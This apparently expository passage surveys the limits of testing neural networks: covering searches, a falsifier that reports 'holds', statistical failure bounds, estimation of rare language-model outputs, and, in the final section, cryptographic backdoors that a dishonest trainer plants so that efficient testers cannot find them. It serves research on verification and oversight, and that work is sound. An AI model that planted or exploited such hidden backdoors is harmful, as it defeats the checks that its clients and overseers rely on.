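The difficulty is that a cover this fine needs at least 19^q candidates for q coordinates, as comparing volumes shows. That is 19 for one coordinate, about 2.5 million for five, and about 10⁴¹ for 32, which is the smallest number of coordinates that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use when they relax the words of a sentence into continuous quantities.

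In the linear model, a formula gives the direction in which the label changes soonest, so ten evenly spaced points along that line can replace the whole cover. But the guarantee then depends on the linear approximation, which is reliable only for small changes. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that enough random candidates will probably form a cover, though this result excludes programs that choose among actual sentences. Running such a program longer gives no guarantee, so somebody would have to check the covering condition directly.

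### Why convergence is not enough

Some searches are certain to approach the worst case eventually, but, as mentioned earlier, there is no limit to how long this can take. Nugent and Deng prove this as follows:

1. Run the search on a network with no error anywhere, and record the first T scenes it tries.
2. Choose a patch of the region that contains none of those scenes.
3. Take a second network that has a large error inside the patch and no error anywhere else.

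The search gets the same results from both networks for its first T tries, so it makes the same choices and misses the patch. This holds for any T. A limit on the slope would help, because a large error would then have to cover a wide patch, but Nugent and Deng could not assume one for their networks.

They report only the worst error that a fixed procedure finds, and they use it to compare training methods. Over the last quarter of the search, the ratio between the worst errors found for Simple-PAT and the next-best method changed by less than 1% on every task. This stability supports the ranking of the methods, but it doesn't show that the search had found the worst scene for any of them.

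### A falsifier that answers "holds"

SobolBox, a competition entrant, only searches for counterexamples, but it returns "holds" when even the most extreme outputs it finds satisfy the property. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound".

The competition provides a check on this confidence, because verifiers answered most of the same questions. The figures below come from Ladner and colleagues. SobolBox gave no credited "holds" answers on the other sets it entered.

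| Set of questions | Inputs | "Holds" answers credited to SobolBox | Properties proved by α,β-CROWN | Violations SobolBox found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 115 | 139 | 42 of 47 |
| Approximated controllers | 4 | 59 | 59 | 1 of 1 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 20 | 20 | 12 of 12 |
| Image generators | 5 | 9 | 8 | 10 of 12 |
| Aircraft maintenance | 400 to 800 | 1 | 45 | 17 of 17 |
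| Sentences | 30 | 0 | 418 | 203 of 662 |

If the verifiers are right, at least 203 of the 204 "holds" answers were correct. SobolBox also had two incorrect results, both on questions about image generators for which other tools found counterexamples. It either missed the counterexamples and answered "holds", or submitted invalid ones. In the worst case, three of 206 "holds" answers (about 1.5%) were wrong.

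That is a good record, but almost all of it comes from networks with two to five inputs, where a search can cover the region fairly densely. With 30 inputs, SobolBox missed more than two thirds of the violations, although it returned "undecided" in those cases rather than "holds". It was not entered in SoundnessBench, whose counterexamples are deliberately hidden. Its record supports trusting a "holds" result for a similar small network, but would be a poor guide to a language model or a network built to deceive a search.

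### From existence to frequency

If testers can't show that failures don't exist, they may still be able to show that failures are rare. In the first section, 358 clean tests of network B showed with 95% confidence that fewer than one input in 120 fails. For n clean tests, the same calculation limits the failure rate p to

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is at most about 3/n.

Testing can bound the failure rate of a system of any size without looking inside it. But a million clean tests still allow up to three failures per million uses, or 3,000 a day for a system that answers a billion questions a day. To claim a rate below one in a billion, the tester would need three billion clean tests.

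The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. It would not cover users who ask different questions, or someone who looks for failures on purpose. The same formula works when each test is a whole search. As Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out, if a paraphrase search fails on all of n random sentences, the formula gives an upper limit on how often that search would succeed on new ones. A better search could succeed more often.

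### Estimating failures too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton asked whether very small probabilities can be estimated without billions of tests. As a stand-in for a failure, they used cases where the model ranks a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. They tested small language models on eight kinds of input, such as English and Spanish text. To get accurate probabilities to compare the estimates with, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind.

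One approach is importance sampling, in which the tester favours inputs likely to produce the target token, then weights the results to correct for this. An input made 1,000 times as likely as usual counts only a thousandth as much. The method is accurate in principle, but if the search finds no input that produces the token, the estimate is zero.

Another approach, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), divides each recorded activation into a part that makes the target token more likely and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. A thousand real inputs give a million artificial activations. But the two parts may be related, so some combinations may never occur in the real model.

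Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, adapted a third approach, multilevel splitting. Its score is the target token's score minus the highest other score, and the event occurs when this reaches zero. The method works like this:

1. Start with a population of typical activations.
2. Set a threshold that some of them exceed, and record what share does.
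3. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move the copies at random, without letting any fall below the threshold.
5. Repeat with a higher threshold until the event occurs, then multiply the recorded shares.

If half the population survives each round, 20 rounds correspond to a probability of 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Each round only requires estimating a probability near one half.

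Splitting can still miss a failure the same way a search can. With 20 random starting points on network A, there is a 36% chance that none lies in the narrow dent. If none does, and the moves are too small to cross the flat stretch between the dents, the population gathers at the bottom of the wide dent and the estimate falls towards zero, even though one input in 120 fails.

Working with activations also raises Christiano's problem of how much freedom to allow. Parulekar and Liu limit the random moves with a simple statistical model of typical activations. They attribute some large underestimates to relationships between activations that the model doesn't capture.

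### Which estimate should one trust?

Parulekar and Liu compared the methods on 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting came closest to the true probabilities on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

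The ranking depends on the cost of each kind of error. With the true probability q and the estimate p, Wu and Hilton used the loss

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. QLD does better than splitting under this loss because its errors are mostly overestimates, which the loss penalizes less. When the loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting does better in two of the three models and about as well as QLD in the third.

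Wu and Hilton's results favoured importance sampling. In two of their models, its two versions had average losses between 2.2 and 3.3, compared with 3.8 and 4.9 for QLD. Before calculating these losses, however, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which also removed estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu object that a developer who needs the estimate would not have those probabilities. The values used as true probabilities are also uncertain, because a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

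None of these estimates comes with a guarantee like the 3/n limit. They also concern a single token in models with at most four layers, a much simpler case than a harmful answer from a large model. An alternative may be to calculate the probability from the weights, without sampling. According to Parulekar and Liu, Wu and colleagues did this in 2026 and sometimes got better results than sampling, but only for wide networks with random weights.

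In 2025 Jones and colleagues used forecasting instead. A language model can give different answers to the same query, so each query has some probability of producing a given bad behaviour. In a large deployment, the queries with the highest probabilities matter most. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 test queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000, and one in 10,000 among 10,000. If the pattern continues, the highest probability among 10 million queries will be one in ten.

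Jones and colleagues fit such patterns with extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The method assumes that the rarest queries follow the same trend as the less rare ones. A separate cluster of failures, like network A's narrow dent, might not show up in the test queries.

### Flaws that no efficient search can find

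Cryptography shows that a better search will not help for some networks. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir studied the case of a client who pays someone else to train a classifier. A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer for any input by altering the input slightly.

Their first theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A signature is a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Under this assumption, a trainer can make a backdoored version of any classifier, and **an efficient tester who can only run the two versions has a negligible chance of finding any input on which they differ**. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. The backdoored version changes its answer only when the input contains a valid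 signature, so finding such an input would amount to forging a signature.

A tester who reads the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. In the second theorem, the tester therefore has all the weights and the training data. This theorem covers a more limited type of network, in which the first layer is random and training adjusts only the last. The dishonest trainer draws the first layer from a rigged distribution. If a certain problem about noisy linear equations is hard, as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish this network from an honestly trained one. A similar theorem covers simple random ReLU networks under a different assumption.

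This limits proof as well as search. Suppose the honest network is robust and the backdoored one has a counterexample near every input. A sound verifier can't prove that the backdoored network is robust. If it could efficiently prove that the honest one is, its results would distinguish the two networks, which the theorem rules out. An efficient sound verifier must therefore fail to prove that the honest network is robust, apart from rare exceptions.

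The theorems concern deliberately planted flaws. They don't show that ordinary training produces flaws this well hidden, and they don't rule out removing a flaw without finding it, for example by adding random noise to every input. The 3/n limit still holds for a backdoored network, because a randomly drawn input almost never contains a valid signature. But the limit offers no protection once someone with the key chooses the inputs.
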